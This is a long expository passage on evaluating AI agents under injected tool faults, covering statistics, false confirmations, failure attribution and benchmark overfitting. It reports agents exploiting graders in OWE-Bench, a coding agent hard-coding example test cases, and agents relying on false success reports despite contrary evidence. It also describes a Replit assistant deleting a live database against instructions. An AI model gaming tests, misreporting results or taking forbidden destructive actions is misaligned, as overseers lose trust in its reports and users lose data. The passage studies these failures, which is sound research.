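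Even a well-paired experiment with many runs can have too few tasks to estimate an effect precisely. *UndoBench* compared plain retries with retries that carried a key, which lets a server recognise a repeated request. With 960 pairs of runs for each method, the keys raised recovery on cleanly solved runs from 42.77 to 53.49 percent. Treating the runs as independent would give a 95 percent interval for the gain of roughly 6 to 16 points. But the runs covered only 12 tasks, and resampling whole tasks gave an interval of 0 to 24 points.

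The interval around the average gain is so wide because the results differed between tasks. Recovery rose from 40 to 100 percent for renewing a subscription, where the server recognised the keys, but stayed at zero for renewing a service agreement, where the server ignored them. The average gain depends on how many of the servers support keys, so a team choosing between the two methods would learn more from the results for each task.

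Before starting, the tester can work out the smallest difference that the test would detect four times in five, which is about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. In the paired example with a 12-point margin, it comes to 17 points, and detecting a 5-point difference would take about 470 tasks. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) did this calculation for a planned experiment with 144 tasks, 288 starting points and three runs per condition from each starting point. The experiment would reliably detect only differences of at least 8 to 10 points, although an earlier draft gave the figure as 4 to 5. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) calculates the within-task correlation from the paired differences, which is the right figure for this kind of test.

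Testing many faults also produces false alarms. If a tester runs five agents under each of 12 faults and compares the results with each agent's clean runs, that makes 60 comparisons, and about three will look significant at the usual 5 percent threshold even if no fault has any effect. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, corrects for this across all comparisons, including any the tester might prefer not to report.

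### A careful test of recovery advice

*AgentFaultBench* (Sachin Gupta, 2026) applies many of these precautions in testing whether advice helps an agent finish a task after a tool fails. The agents work in a private copy of GitLab, a service that stores code and tracks problems as "issues". They read some files, check the existing issues, create one new issue, write a report and verify the result. Besides clean runs, the test includes two kinds of rate limit, a forged verification result, a burst of rejected changes, and a permission that disappears after a change.

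If an agent tries to finish while a required step is missing, it can get one more turn. In one condition, a message lists the unfinished steps and gives advice. In the other, a neutral message only offers the extra turn. The plan for the main study was 1,944 runs across nine tasks, two agent frameworks, six fault conditions, three feedback policies (including an older form of advice), two repetitions and three older OpenAI models. This gave 216 matched pairs per model for comparing advice with the neutral message.

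| Model | Advice better | Advice worse | Same result | Pairs missing a result | Effect of advice (points) | Range with missing results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 20 | 194 | 0 | −8.33 | −8.33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8 | 8 | 193 | 7 | 0.00 | −3.24 to +1.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 1 | 184 | 28 | +1.06 | −4.63 to +11.11 |

The last column shows the lowest and highest effects possible given the missing results. For GPT-4.1, the observed effect is close to zero, but because 28 pairs are incomplete, the effect across all pairs could range from modest harm to a large benefit. These ranges aren't confidence intervals, because they don't account for chance variation in the observed results.

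The harm to GPT-4o mini looks clear, but its statistical significance depends on whether tasks or kinds of incident are treated as independent. Treating the nine tasks as independent gives a p-value of 0.047 after correction for the three models. However, the tasks come from only three kinds of incident, and grouping them that way gives 0.25, which is the lowest two-sided value this test can produce with three groups, however strong the effect.

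With the neutral message, GPT-4.1 left the correct files and issue in all 32 clean runs but met all the requirements in only 17. In the other 15, it skipped required reading and checks and didn't give its final answer in the required format. Without clean runs, a tester might have blamed poor recovery for similar failures in runs with injected faults.

The neutral message was an equally important control. In an earlier experiment, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 44 of 144 runs without any message, 89 with advice and 93 with the neutral message. Without the neutral-message runs, the gain would have seemed to depend on the advice.

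Sachin Gupta later revised the feedback and tested it with GPT-4o mini on six related tasks where the new version hadn't been used before. With the revised feedback, 161 of 192 planned runs ended in the correct state and one result was missing, against 142 of 192 with the neutral message. The gain is therefore between 9.90 and 10.42 percentage points, depending on whether the missing run succeeded. The revised feedback also included information about what had happened to the agent's earlier actions, so the study can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of that information. The study also provides little evidence about newer models. On the familiar tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 got the same result with both kinds of feedback in all 96 pairs, because it already completed every case that allowed a recovery.

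## What a failed run shows about the agent

An agent can end a run with the wrong bookings because of a weakness of its own, a weakness in its harness or a mistake in the test. A failure counts against the agent only if the injected fault took effect and the agent had some way to succeed, either by completing the task or by honestly reporting that it couldn't. If the agent is criticized for trusting false information despite contrary evidence, it must also have been able to see that evidence before relying on the information.

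Admission checks can show before a run that a task has a solution. Fu and colleagues, for example, run a known solution to each of their tasks. It is harder to predict whether the agent will see the evidence, because the agent chooses what to look at and may choose differently on each run.

### What counts as contrary evidence

He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, studied this problem with simulated airline and retail customer-service tasks. They used four silent faults:

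- A reservation shows a return date earlier than the outbound flight.
- A payment record shows the wrong type of payment.
- An order shows the wrong option for an item.
- A flight change has no effect, but the tool reports success, much like the false confirmation in the booking run.

The researchers call evidence against a fault *counterevidence* if it meets five requirements. Its source must be at least as authoritative as the source of the false information. It must concern the same booking or item, and the same state or request. The fault must not have altered it to agree with the false information. It must also contradict the false information when combined with what the agent already knows about the task and its tools.

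The last requirement rules out evidence that only the tester could interpret. For example, a product record lists every valid version of a product, but the agent can use it to detect a wrong option in an order only after seeing which version the customer ordered.

He et al. then determine the order of three events: the false information reaches the agent, the counterevidence becomes complete, and the agent first uses the affected fact. A use is any message or tool call that depends on the fact, whether or not the agent gets it right. An agent *adopts* the fault if it treats the false information as true in at least one use. In the booking run, the agent first used the false confirmation when it moved the hotel to Thursday. It opened the itinerary only afterwards, so its counterevidence came late.

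The benchmark admits a case only if an agent with ordinary access could obtain the counterevidence before first use. He et al. found 30 such cases for each fault and gave each of five agents the cases whose tasks it had already solved without the fault. This produced 1,191 runs, and the fault took effect in all but two. Three people independently checked a sample of 120 runs, and the automatic labels for adoption matched the final human labels in 111.

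### When agents saw the contradiction

The main analysis uses one run per agent and case. For the wrong return date and the wrong payment type, evidence against the false value was visible before the agent first used it in every run the researchers could classify. Agents adopted the wrong date in all 149 runs, even though the outbound date was in the same record, and the wrong payment type in 89 of 150. These counts support the claim that agents relied on false information despite visible evidence against it, but "visible" means only that the evidence was in the agent's context, and the agent may never have compared the two dates.

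The results were very different for the flight change that had no effect. Agents accepted the false success report in 101 of 141 runs. The table shows when each agent saw that the reservation hadn't changed.

| Agent | Runs | Before first use | After first use | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
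| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| **All runs** | **141** | **57** | **27** | **57** |
| **Runs that adopted the false report** | **101** | **17** | **27** | **57** |

In only 17 of the 101 runs where the agent adopted the false report had it seen the contradiction first. In another 27 it saw the contradiction afterwards, and in 57 it never did. Agents that saw the contradiction first adopted the report 30 percent of the time, while all the others adopted it. Adoption by the others is almost automatic, because an agent that has seen only a success message has no particular reason to doubt it.

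Agents that look first may be more careful in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that seeing the contradiction protected them. A paired experiment with the two DeepSeek agents provides better evidence. When He and colleagues changed the reservation so that it falsely agreed with the success message, adoption rose from 47 of the 56 runs to all 56, so the contradiction had apparently prevented adoption in nine runs.

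### Is an agent that never checks at fault?

DeepSeek V4 Pro adopted the false report in all 30 of its runs and never saw the contradiction. This is arguably the agent's own fault, because a lookup would have exposed the problem, and He and colleagues had confirmed that the lookup was possible in every case. A traveller who turns up on the wrong day loses just as much whether the agent ignored the evidence or never looked for it.

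This criticism is fair when the expected loss from not checking exceeds the cost of checking. Suppose one confirmation in 1,000 is false and a missed flight change costs the traveller $400. Each unchecked change then carries an expected loss of 40 cents, which is probably more than another lookup costs. If a missed change cost only a few cents to fix, checking every time would waste money.

Failing to check a change and disbelieving the result of a check are different weaknesses that need different remedies. The harness could help an agent that doesn't check by reading the reservation back to it after every change, but this would do little for an agent that has already read the unchanged reservation and still tells the traveller that the flight has moved.

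Whether an agent checks its data also depends on its tools. He et al. repeated 115 runs after removing a cue to reread the reservation. The number of runs in which the agent reread it fell from 61 to 18, and none of those 18 included a reread before first use. Adoption rose from 76 runs to all 115. The agents and faults were the same, so a tester who reported only the adoption rate would have blamed the agents for an increase caused by the interface change.

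Each count from the 141 runs therefore supports a different claim:

| Count | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| 101 of 141 runs adopted the false report | The false report often affected what agents said or did |
| 84 of 141 runs used the report before seeing any contradiction | Agents often didn't check a success message before relying on it |
| 17 of 57 runs adopted the report after seeing the contradiction | Agents sometimes relied on the report despite evidence against it |
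| 26 of 27 runs with a late contradiction no longer endorsed the report at the end | Agents that checked late usually changed their minds |

The last row covers revision, which is separate from avoiding the error and from repairing its effects. An agent may admit that the flight hasn't moved and still leave the hotel booking on Thursday. In 14 of the 17 runs in the third row, the agent endorsed the false report to the end, so seeing the contradiction early did not guarantee that the agent would correct the report later.

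The timing of counterevidence can also vary between runs of the same case. Among the agents that He and colleagues ran repeatedly, 11 of 89 agent-case pairs had counterevidence at different stages in different runs. A tester therefore has to work out the order of events separately for each run.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

When several faults occur in one run, the tester also has to work out which of them caused the failure. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) defines the step to look for as the earliest one that introduces a decisive error the agents don't repair before the run ends. Steps that only pass the error on don't count.

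Careful readers can disagree about the step at which a failure began. In 88 failed runs with existing human labels, Wang and colleagues placed the origin of the failure at the labelled step in 40, earlier in 37 and later in 11. Some disagreement was inevitable because they were looking for the first relevant error, while the human labels marked the step whose correction would have prevented the failure.

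Human labelers can also blame an agent for something the harness did. Wang and colleagues searched the full collection and found that a content filter had crashed the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 runs of one system. In 25 of these, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The labelers blamed a different agent for 21 of those 25 failures.

A trace can show that an error came before a failure, but the run might have failed without it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* argues that showing causation requires an experiment in which the tester restores the run to an earlier state, changes only the suspected cause, and lets the same agent continue. For a run with two injected faults, the tester can restore the state just before the first fault and continue from there several times under each of the four conditions used to test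 for compounding.

Suppose the continuations succeed at these rates:

- neither fault: 90 percent
- only fault A: 80 percent
- only fault B: 70 percent
- both faults: 20 percent

Together, the faults lower the success rate by 70 percentage points. Adding A lowers it by 10 points without B and 50 with B, for an average of 30. Adding B lowers it by 20 points without A and 60 with A, for an average of 40. These averages, called *Shapley values*, divide the whole loss between the faults. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses them to divide responsibility among interacting steps, but validates the method only on synthetic cases. The averages don't show that 40 of the 70 points are lost only when both faults are present, so the tester should report all four success rates.

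Some faults can't be separated this way. In the booking run, the timeout hits the second flight request, which the agent sends only because the first confirmation was false, so removing the false confirmation also removes the timeout. Correcting the confirmation later in the trace doesn't solve this, because the hotel booking has already moved and the agent would be working with a history that doesn't match the actual bookings.

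A restored run also has to behave like the original. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* tested this with a fixed program in place of a model, in an environment whose tools failed at random. The restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states tested, so comparing them only with one another would have missed the problem. But they differed from the original run in 9 states when 5 percent of tool calls failed, and in 20 states when 20 percent failed. The saved state left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed. Saving that position removed every difference.

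### How well models diagnose failures

Finding the cause of a failure by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers have tried giving the traces to language models. *When Agentic Executions Fail* introduces AgentChaosBench, which is separate from the AgentChaos toolkit, to test how well this works. Its traces come from five multi-agent systems, and each of the 250 faulty traces contains a single injected fault.

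The best model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, named the right type of fault in 24.8 percent of the faulty traces, compared with about 9 percent for random guessing. It found the faulty component in 31 percent of the traces that had one, and got both the type and the component right in 22 percent.

Obvious faults were much easier to identify. DeepSeek included the right answer among its first three guesses in 24 of 25 traces with a failed tool, but in only 1 of 25 where a safety check had wrongly approved a forbidden request. Giving the models a clean trace of the same task helped with some faults. It raised one smaller model's success at finding an overloaded context by 55 percentage points, but made all the models tested slightly worse at finding corrupted tool output.

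Because no trace in AgentChaosBench has two faults, its results don't show how well models handle overlapping ones, which are probably harder to diagnose.

In a narrower study, He and colleagues tested whether automated methods could tell that an agent had adopted a known fault and find the step where it first did so. One of the best methods, an adapted version of the diagnostic tool AgentRx, caught 82 percent of the adoptions, and 82 percent of the adoptions it reported were real. But it found the exact step in only 51 percent of the runs. It also wrongly reported adoption in 16 of 30 runs where the agent had met the fault without adopting it, compared with 8 of 39 clean runs. The method seems to have partly confused the presence of a fault with the agent's reliance on it.

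The method caught at least 90 percent of adoptions when counterevidence appeared somewhere in the trace, but only 9 percent when none appeared. In the runs without counterevidence, the agent hadn't checked, so a tester who relied on such a method would miss most of these failures.

A correct diagnosis may also be a guess. In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) asked seven models to find injected faults in database systems. The models named the right cause 48 percent of the time on average. In about 18 percent of its correct answers, each model had inspected less than half of the evidence linking the cause to the symptom. This happened only when the fault produced an explicit failure, which may have given the models enough information to guess. The grader accepted only one line of evidence per case, so it may also have missed some valid investigations.

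Models do better when they have to repair a run. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gave 13 frontier models 62 failed runs averaging 66 steps. Each model could replace one action, after which the original agent continued from that point. Because some runs succeed on a second attempt without help, the researchers compared this with a placebo in which the agent repeated its own action and continued.

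The best-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo. None of the differences between models was statistically reliable, and there were five failures that no model could repair. A successful repair doesn't necessarily reveal the original cause, since a later action can sometimes undo an earlier mistake, but it shows that the failure was still avoidable at the point of the repair.

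These poor results matter most for natural failures, where no injector has recorded what went wrong.

### How natural failures differ

Natural failures often have more than one cause. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs, 88 of them from the collection with human labels, and recorded a second, independent fault in 34. In 8 of those 34, the second fault was in the harness. These double faults are a good reason to test agents with several faults. The sample can't show how common they are across all runs, because it contains only failures and a run with two faults is more likely to fail. Also, nobody has checked how often people would agree with the language model's annotations.

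In 40 of the failed runs, the first error was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 25, an agent made something up. Only 8 began with a fault in a tool or an outside system, where most injected-failure tests put their faults. The runs came from research benchmarks, and an agent that depends on many company services would probably meet more tool faults. Even so, a good score under tool faults may be a poor guide to the mistakes that agents make when their tools work.

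Injected errors can also leave clues that natural ones don't. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) compared how often a simple word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 found the first faulty turn in a run. The classifier, which could see only one turn at a time, was right for 65.7 percent of injected failures and 20.0 percent of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 was right for 48.1 and 54.5 percent. The two tied overall only because about two thirds of the failures were injected.

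Some of this contrast may come from the tasks, since every failure in the coding tasks was injected, while most failures in the tool-use tasks were natural. But in a follow-up limited to the tool-use tasks, the words of a turn still gave extra help with injected failures and not with natural ones. A diagnostic method that does well on injected errors may therefore have learned to recognise the injection.

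The way a tester generates faults can change the mix of visible and silent failures. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compared faults written by language models with faults from a rule-based tool in OpenStack, a system for running cloud services. On the same functions, the language models' faults caused more visible crashes, while the rule-based faults exposed more silent corruption.

### Whether the scores predict reliability in use

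No published study appears to have compared agents' scores under injected faults with their failure rates in deployment. The claim that a high-scoring agent is reliable therefore rests on how plausible the test is and on a little indirect evidence.

In the closest comparison, Kwok and colleagues tested how well three models diagnosed injected faults and ten real database incidents. GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 found the cause of 18, 50 and 82 percent of the injected faults, and 10, 45 and 70 percent of the real incidents. The models ranked in the same order on both, but that would happen by chance one time in six. They also differ so much in general ability that almost any reasonable test would rank them this way.

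The order held even though the injected and real incidents had no category of fault in common, which is mildly encouraging. But the test measured how well models find faults in a database, not how well an agent does its own work while its tools are failing. The real incidents were past problems replayed in a test environment, so they provide no failure rate for agents in use.

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, argue that developers should judge agent benchmarks by how well their rankings hold up on new cases. They cite a competition that gave each team a public score and a score on hidden tasks. The rank correlation between the two scores (1 means identical rankings, 0 means unrelated ones) was 0.69 for 20 teams in the planning contest and −0.13 for 13 teams in the execution contest. The second figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range from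 −0.64 to 0.45. Neither contest measured performance in real use, which may differ from the public test even more than the hidden tasks did.

An agent can also do well in internal assessments and then fail seriously in use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes several such cases, including a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. These cases can't show how well a test predicts failures in general, because nobody counted the agents that passed similar assessments and then worked well.

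In deployment, a person may catch an error that would count as a failure in a test where the agent works alone. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed practitioners and found that 68 percent of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Agents have become more capable since the survey and may now work longer without help.

A company that deploys agents could collect the missing evidence itself. It would record an agent's test scores before deployment, then log each real fault the agent meets and whether the agent handles it correctly. If one tool call in 1,000 goes wrong, 100,000 calls would provide about 100 faults, enough to estimate how often the agent handles faults correctly to within about 10 percentage points, if the faults are independent. Loud faults would appear in the logs, but to find silent ones the company would have to check a random sample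 of apparently successful runs against the underlying records. It would also need data from several agents doing similar work, because one agent's results can't show whether higher test scores go with fewer failures.

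## Telling a robust agent from one tuned to the test

A test's scores become a poorer guide to reliability once developers know which faults it contains, because they can raise an agent's score on those faults without improving how it handles others. This needn't be cheating, since fixing the failures found in a test is ordinary engineering, and some fixes will help with other faults too. But an agent that handles only the tested faults can score as well as one that handles faults in general, and the two will behave very differently when something new breaks. A tuned agent may not suspect that it is being tested, so searching its traces for suspicion won't reveal the tuning.

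### How an agent comes to fit a test

Training is the most direct way for an agent to become tuned to the test. If developers train the booking agent on many runs in which the airline's tool returns a false confirmation, the agent may learn to check important changes against the records, or it may learn only to open the itinerary after every flight change. Both habits earn the same score on this fault. A false confirmation from the hotel's tool would reveal the difference, because an agent with only the second habit would accept it.

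Training can also teach habits that cause trouble when tools fail. In *SENTINEL*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-service agent that earned a reward of 1 for completing a task and lost 0.15 each time it immediately repeated an identical tool call. The penalty was meant to stop the agent from looping. Repeating a call is usually pointless while every tool works, but it is often the right response to a timeout, so an agent trained this way might be slow to retry.

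Developers can also build a harness around the listed faults. MedGuard, which checks an agent's reads and writes of patient records, has a remedy for each of the six classes of fault in its main test. Zhan and colleagues used 45 tasks from 12 groups of patients for development and 255 tasks from 88 other groups for testing. The results therefore show that the remedies work for new patients, but not how well they work against new faults. The researchers also tested two conditions that MedGuard wasn't designed for. It failed completely when a successful write was briefly invisible, as described earlier. When another program was writing equivalent entries at the same time, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 60 of 120 runs with MedGuard and 3 without it.

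An agent can also learn tricks that satisfy the scorer, such as stopping at the first sign of trouble in a test with many impossible tasks. Held-out faults won't expose this, because the trick works as well on new faults. Before releasing each task in *OWE-Bench*, a benchmark of long engineering tasks, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) looked for such tricks by telling agents to get the highest score they could without doing the intended work. They let some of the agents read the grader's code. They later audited 2,912 ordinary runs and found attempts to exploit the test in 38. Eight of those attempts had earned points, which the researchers removed.

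| What the agent has fitted | Typical results | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Faults it met in training | High scores on known faults, lower scores on new types | The type of fault |
| Faults its harness expects | The harness helps until the fault moves or the error message changes | The placement and wording |
| The scorer | One measure improves and the others don't, on old and new faults alike | The measure, or read the traces |

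### What happened when the cases changed

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, so the coding agent acted as the developer. When building an agent from scratch, the coding agent received a written requirement and two example cases to test its work on. The researchers then froze the finished agent and ran it on six hidden cases, which also covered parts of the requirement that the examples left out.

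Eleven of these 50 building runs scored at least 90 out of 100 at the end of development. Their agents averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases, slightly below the 11.2 average for all 50, so a high development score did not indicate a better agent. In one of the eleven, the coding agent had written the two example cases into the program.

The drop from 90 to 9.9 probably overstates the overfitting. The hidden cases tested more of the requirement, and 58 percent of the hidden runs the researchers traced failed a basic check, nearly always because the agent crashed or ran out of time. Some of those crashes may come from code that fits only the examples, but others may come from bad code.

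Five other tasks in AgentSWE give a cleaner comparison, because the visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. In these tasks, the coding agents started with agents that already worked, and their improved versions beat the originals by 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones. Some of this gap is due to luck, because the researchers kept the version with the highest visible score, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

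Luck is a less likely explanation for the results on PinchBench, one of the five tasks. Two coding agents built systems that searched a request for keywords and then followed a procedure written for that kind of visible task. The systems' scores rose by 8.1 and 59.4 points on the visible cases and fell by 15.2 and 15.1 on the hidden ones. A developer who looked only at the visible cases would have replaced the original agent with a worse one.

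MedGuard's results depended on which call failed. In the standard test, a temporary server error could hit a checking call that MedGuard made before the agent's own call, so the agent never encountered the error. With GPT-OSS-20B, MedGuard raised safe success from 70.0 to 92.2 percent across all the faults. But when Zhan and colleagues moved the temporary error to the operation the agent needed, MedGuard lowered safe success by 2.75 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.76 to 4.98.

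These two results aren't directly comparable, because the gain covers every class of fault and the loss covers only temporary errors, in a separate set of runs. Even so, the loss is good evidence that MedGuard's benefit depends on where the faults are placed. This could happen without anyone gaming the test, because the injector broke the first suitable call, and MedGuard's design often made that one of its own calls.

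MedGuard's advantage also shrank on outside tasks. With three of four models, it scored 14 to 19 points higher on the main tasks than plain written instructions about checking data. On 100 questions from another benchmark, which required no changes to records, it had no clear advantage with any of the four models.

Training on faults can still help an agent handle faults it hasn't met. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to direct investigations of faults in cloud services, using 23 tasks that covered 11 types of fault. On 63 other tasks, the system's success rate rose from 33.7 to 42.9 percent.

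The paper's abstract describes all 63 tasks as having unseen fault types, but according to the paper's description of the split, 15 tasks have fault types used in training and the other 48 cover 15 new types. The overall gain is therefore measured across both familiar and new fault types. It also varied greatly with what the system had to do.

| Job | Tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
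| Detect a fault | 22 | 65.5% | 90.9% |
| Locate it | 22 | 22.7% | 18.2% |
| Explain its cause | 12 | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| Repair it | 7 | 14.3% | 14.3% |

Nearly all of the overall gain comes from better detection. A system that just reported faults more often would also score higher on detection, so a test like this needs plenty of healthy services as well as broken ones.

The fall in locating faults amounts to one task in 22, which is weak evidence by itself, but it recurred when Yang and colleagues ran 37 of the harder tasks five times each. In those runs, success at locating faults fell from 26.2 to 21.5 percent, while success at explaining them rose from 7.3 to 29.1 percent. The paper says the fall occurs because the trained model explores too much and confuses several anomalies, but also because it stops exploring too early. These two explanations are hard to reconcile.

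### Holding out types, placements and combinations

A "held-out" test can be new in several ways, and an agent may cope with one but not another, so the tester should vary one at a time. Suppose the booking agent's developers have practised with false confirmations from the airline's tool and with out-of-date itineraries, but only separately.

| What is new | Example | What a drop suggests |
|---|---|---|
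| The placement | The hotel's tool returns the false confirmation | The agent or harness distrusts one particular tool |
| The type | The hotel's tool leaves one night out of its reply | The agent has learned particular symptoms |
| The combination | The airline's confirmation is false, and the itinerary that would expose it is out of date | The agent's defence against one fault relies on a tool that the other has broken |

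The same agent should also face the known faults on tasks it hasn't seen. Otherwise, a drop in performance under new faults might be due to unfamiliar tasks. If a tester changes the tasks, fault types and placements all at once, they can't tell which change made the agent do worse.

New placements are usually the easiest to create, since the tester can move an existing fault to another tool or a later step. MedGuard's results show that it's worth recording which part of the system encounters the fault. If the harness handles the fault in the original placement but the fault reaches the model in the new one, the two scores measure different parts of the system.

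Deciding what counts as a new type of fault is harder. A wrong port number and a wrong server address have different names, but both make a service unreachable, and an agent that can diagnose one has practised most of what it needs for the other. The tester should therefore group faults by what the agent has to notice and do. A demanding split would hold out a whole group, such as every fault that returns incomplete data, while an easier one would hold out some faults from each group. Reporting results for both would show how far the agent's skill extends.

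If the agent fails when two known faults occur together, the tester should confirm that it still handles each one alone on the same task, using the comparison with clean and single-fault runs described in the section on combining faults. If one of the two faults is a new type, that fault alone may have caused the failure.

### Comparing the drop with a fixed reference

A lower score on hidden faults doesn't prove that anyone tuned the agent to the test, because the hidden faults may be harder. In OWE-Bench, Cole and colleagues used the same formula to score each piece of finished work on the cases the agent could see and on hidden cases. Across 14 models and 21 tasks, the visible scores averaged 18 points higher.

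This gap depended heavily on how closely the hidden cases resembled the visible ones. It averaged 10.6 points where they were similar and 23.8 where they differed by design. In a task to build a payments pipeline that keeps running through injected faults, the hidden scores were 1.6 points higher than the visible ones.

Cole and colleagues therefore warn that a raw gap is not evidence of overfitting. On a concrete-building design task, they compared the agents' gap with the gap for the best-known designs, scored on the same two sets of buildings. The agents' gap was larger by 0.107 on a scale where 1 is the performance ceiling, with a 95 percent interval from 0.019 to 0.187. About half of this excess was associated with building size, which counted for more in the hidden set. The control covers only one task and six models, but it shows how much apparent overfitting can come from the choice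 of cases.

A failure test can use the same calculation. Let *K* and *H* be an agent's success rates under known and hidden faults, and let *K*′ and *H*′ be the rates for a reference that nobody tuned to the known faults. The excess gap is

(*K* − *H*) − (*K*′ − *H*′)

Suppose an agent's success rate falls from 85 to 55 percent under the hidden faults, and the reference's falls from 60 to 45. The raw gap is 30 points, and the excess over the reference's drop is 15. As with compounding faults, the result depends on whether the drop is measured in points or as a proportion. The reference kept three quarters of its success rate. If the agent had done the same, it would have scored about 64 percent, so its shortfall on the proportional scale is 9 points.

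The best reference is the same agent from before its developers saw the test. If that isn't available, an older agent or a fixed script may work, as long as it does reasonably well on the known faults. A reference that scores near zero on them can't drop much further on new faults, so any other agent would look overfitted by comparison.

The excess gap is also hard to measure precisely, because it combines four success rates. If each has a margin of error of 7 points and they are independent, the margin on the excess is 14 points, so the 15-point excess in the example would be barely distinguishable from chance. Giving both agents the same tasks and faults will usually narrow the margin.

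When no good reference exists, the other agents in the test can provide a rough one. In OWE-Bench, 13 of the 14 models scored 10 to 22 points lower on hidden cases than on visible ones, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 35 points lower. All of them faced the same hidden cases, so general difficulty can't explain Argon's larger drop. On two machine-part reconstruction tasks, Argon ranked first on the visible parts but seventh and eighth on the hidden ones. The overall visible and hidden rankings were still similar, with a rank correlation of 0.96. A known test may therefore put most agents in roughly the right order while making them all look more reliable than they are.

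### Scripted opponents

Testers can also compare real agents with the deliberately useless scripts used to check a grader, such as one that restarts everything and one that always gives up. They can write more of these scripts in an afternoon, including one that retries each failed call up to three times and one that switches tools after any error.

For tasks that require language, the tester can put the rule in a simple harness and use an ordinary model for the rest.

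Each script should run under the same faults as the agents, with separate results for each fault type. If "always retry" matches the best agent on timeouts, those timeouts don't test much beyond retrying. The test should then add cases where retrying does harm, such as timeouts that arrive after a write has succeeded.

SRE-Marathon's rule-based script, Runbook, groups alerts by the component named in them, then looks up each alert in a fixed table that covers 18 kinds. Depending on the entry, it restarts the component, runs a second copy or returns to the previous version. It also reports the cause listed in the table. Runbook scored 33.5 out of 100, second of the ten methods behind Keep-agent with 41.3. It linked the alerts for 65.8 percent of faults and reported the right cause for 36.4 percent.

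This result implies that an agent can score in the low thirties without a language model. A score of 20 is therefore no evidence, on this measure, that an agent's model adds anything beyond a lookup table. Even Keep-agent relied on fixed rules to group the alerts.

But the result doesn't show that Runbook can run a service. It repaired only 2.4 percent of the faults, and users had 11 percent more failed or slow requests than in a run with no agent, although chance could explain that difference. The result also doesn't show that scripts beat agents in general, because Tian and colleagues tested only low-cost models.

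The researchers who wrote Runbook's table also wrote the alert rules, so they knew exactly which alerts to expect. In that sense, Runbook is fitted to the test, and a script wouldn't have the same advantage in an unfamiliar service. Rerunning every method with different alert rules but the same Runbook table would show how much of Runbook's score depended on that knowledge. The agents' scores would probably drop less, since agents can read an alert they haven't seen before.

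### The case for training on faults

It still makes sense for developers to train agents on faults, since they know many of the ones their agents will meet. SENTINEL provides some evidence that practice on past failures works. One model searched a small agent's failed runs for common mistakes, and another wrote new tasks that targeted those mistakes. Training on these tasks raised the agent's success rate on a retail benchmark from 66.4 to 74.9 percent, while training on general tasks raised it to 69.0 percent.

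Wang and colleagues started with an agent that had already learned from example runs. General training lowered its success rate from 74.3 to 68.1 percent, while training on its failures instead raised it to 78.1 percent. They suggest that general training may have led the agent to repeat calls in loops or exploit flaws in the reward. The test used different customers and orders from the training, but the same tools and company policies. They also acknowledge that learning from observed failures doesn't guarantee coverage of rare ones.

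The choice between a tuned and an untuned agent depends on how often the agent will meet faults it was tuned to handle. Suppose a tuned agent handles 90 percent of these known faults and 50 percent of new ones, while an untuned agent handles 70 percent of both. If known faults make up 80 percent of real incidents, the tuned agent will handle 82 percent of all incidents. It is the better choice as long as known faults make up more than half of incidents, assuming that new faults do no more harm than known ones. The tuning becomes a problem when the agent's developers report the 90 percent as a measure of general robustness.

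The regular checks that airline pilots must pass have a similar problem, because their standardised scenarios make the emergencies fairly predictable. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes a 2013 study by the NASA psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams. Pilots in the study responded well to emergencies in the form they had rehearsed, and less well when the same emergencies arose in an unfamiliar way.

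That finding supports more varied practice. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* recommends simulator training with variable, unexpected scenarios. In simulator research, unpredictable and varied training improved how pilots later handled an unexpected situation. The groups didn't differ significantly on control tests, so those tests alone would not have shown the benefit.

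Rehearsal is still worthwhile. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees performance and stress responses* credits training with helping to reduce fatal accidents from 40 per million flights in 1959 to 0.14 in recent years, though aircraft have also improved greatly. Pilots differ from language models in many ways, including their physical response to surprise, so these studies can't show how an agent will behave. But they do suggest varying the type, place and timing of faults in training and holding some back for the test.

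### Private schedules and their cost

A fault is held out only while developers don't know about it. The simplest precaution is to draw a new fault schedule for each round of testing. A new random seed produces new combinations with almost no extra work, but they all come from the same catalogue of faults. Developers who have the catalogue can train on all of it, so the tester also needs some private fault types.

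If a company tries 20 versions of its agent and keeps the one with the highest private score, it has tuned the agent to the private test, even without seeing any of the faults. Testers can limit this by restricting the number of attempts and returning only an overall score. They can then test the chosen version on a fault schedule that nobody has used.

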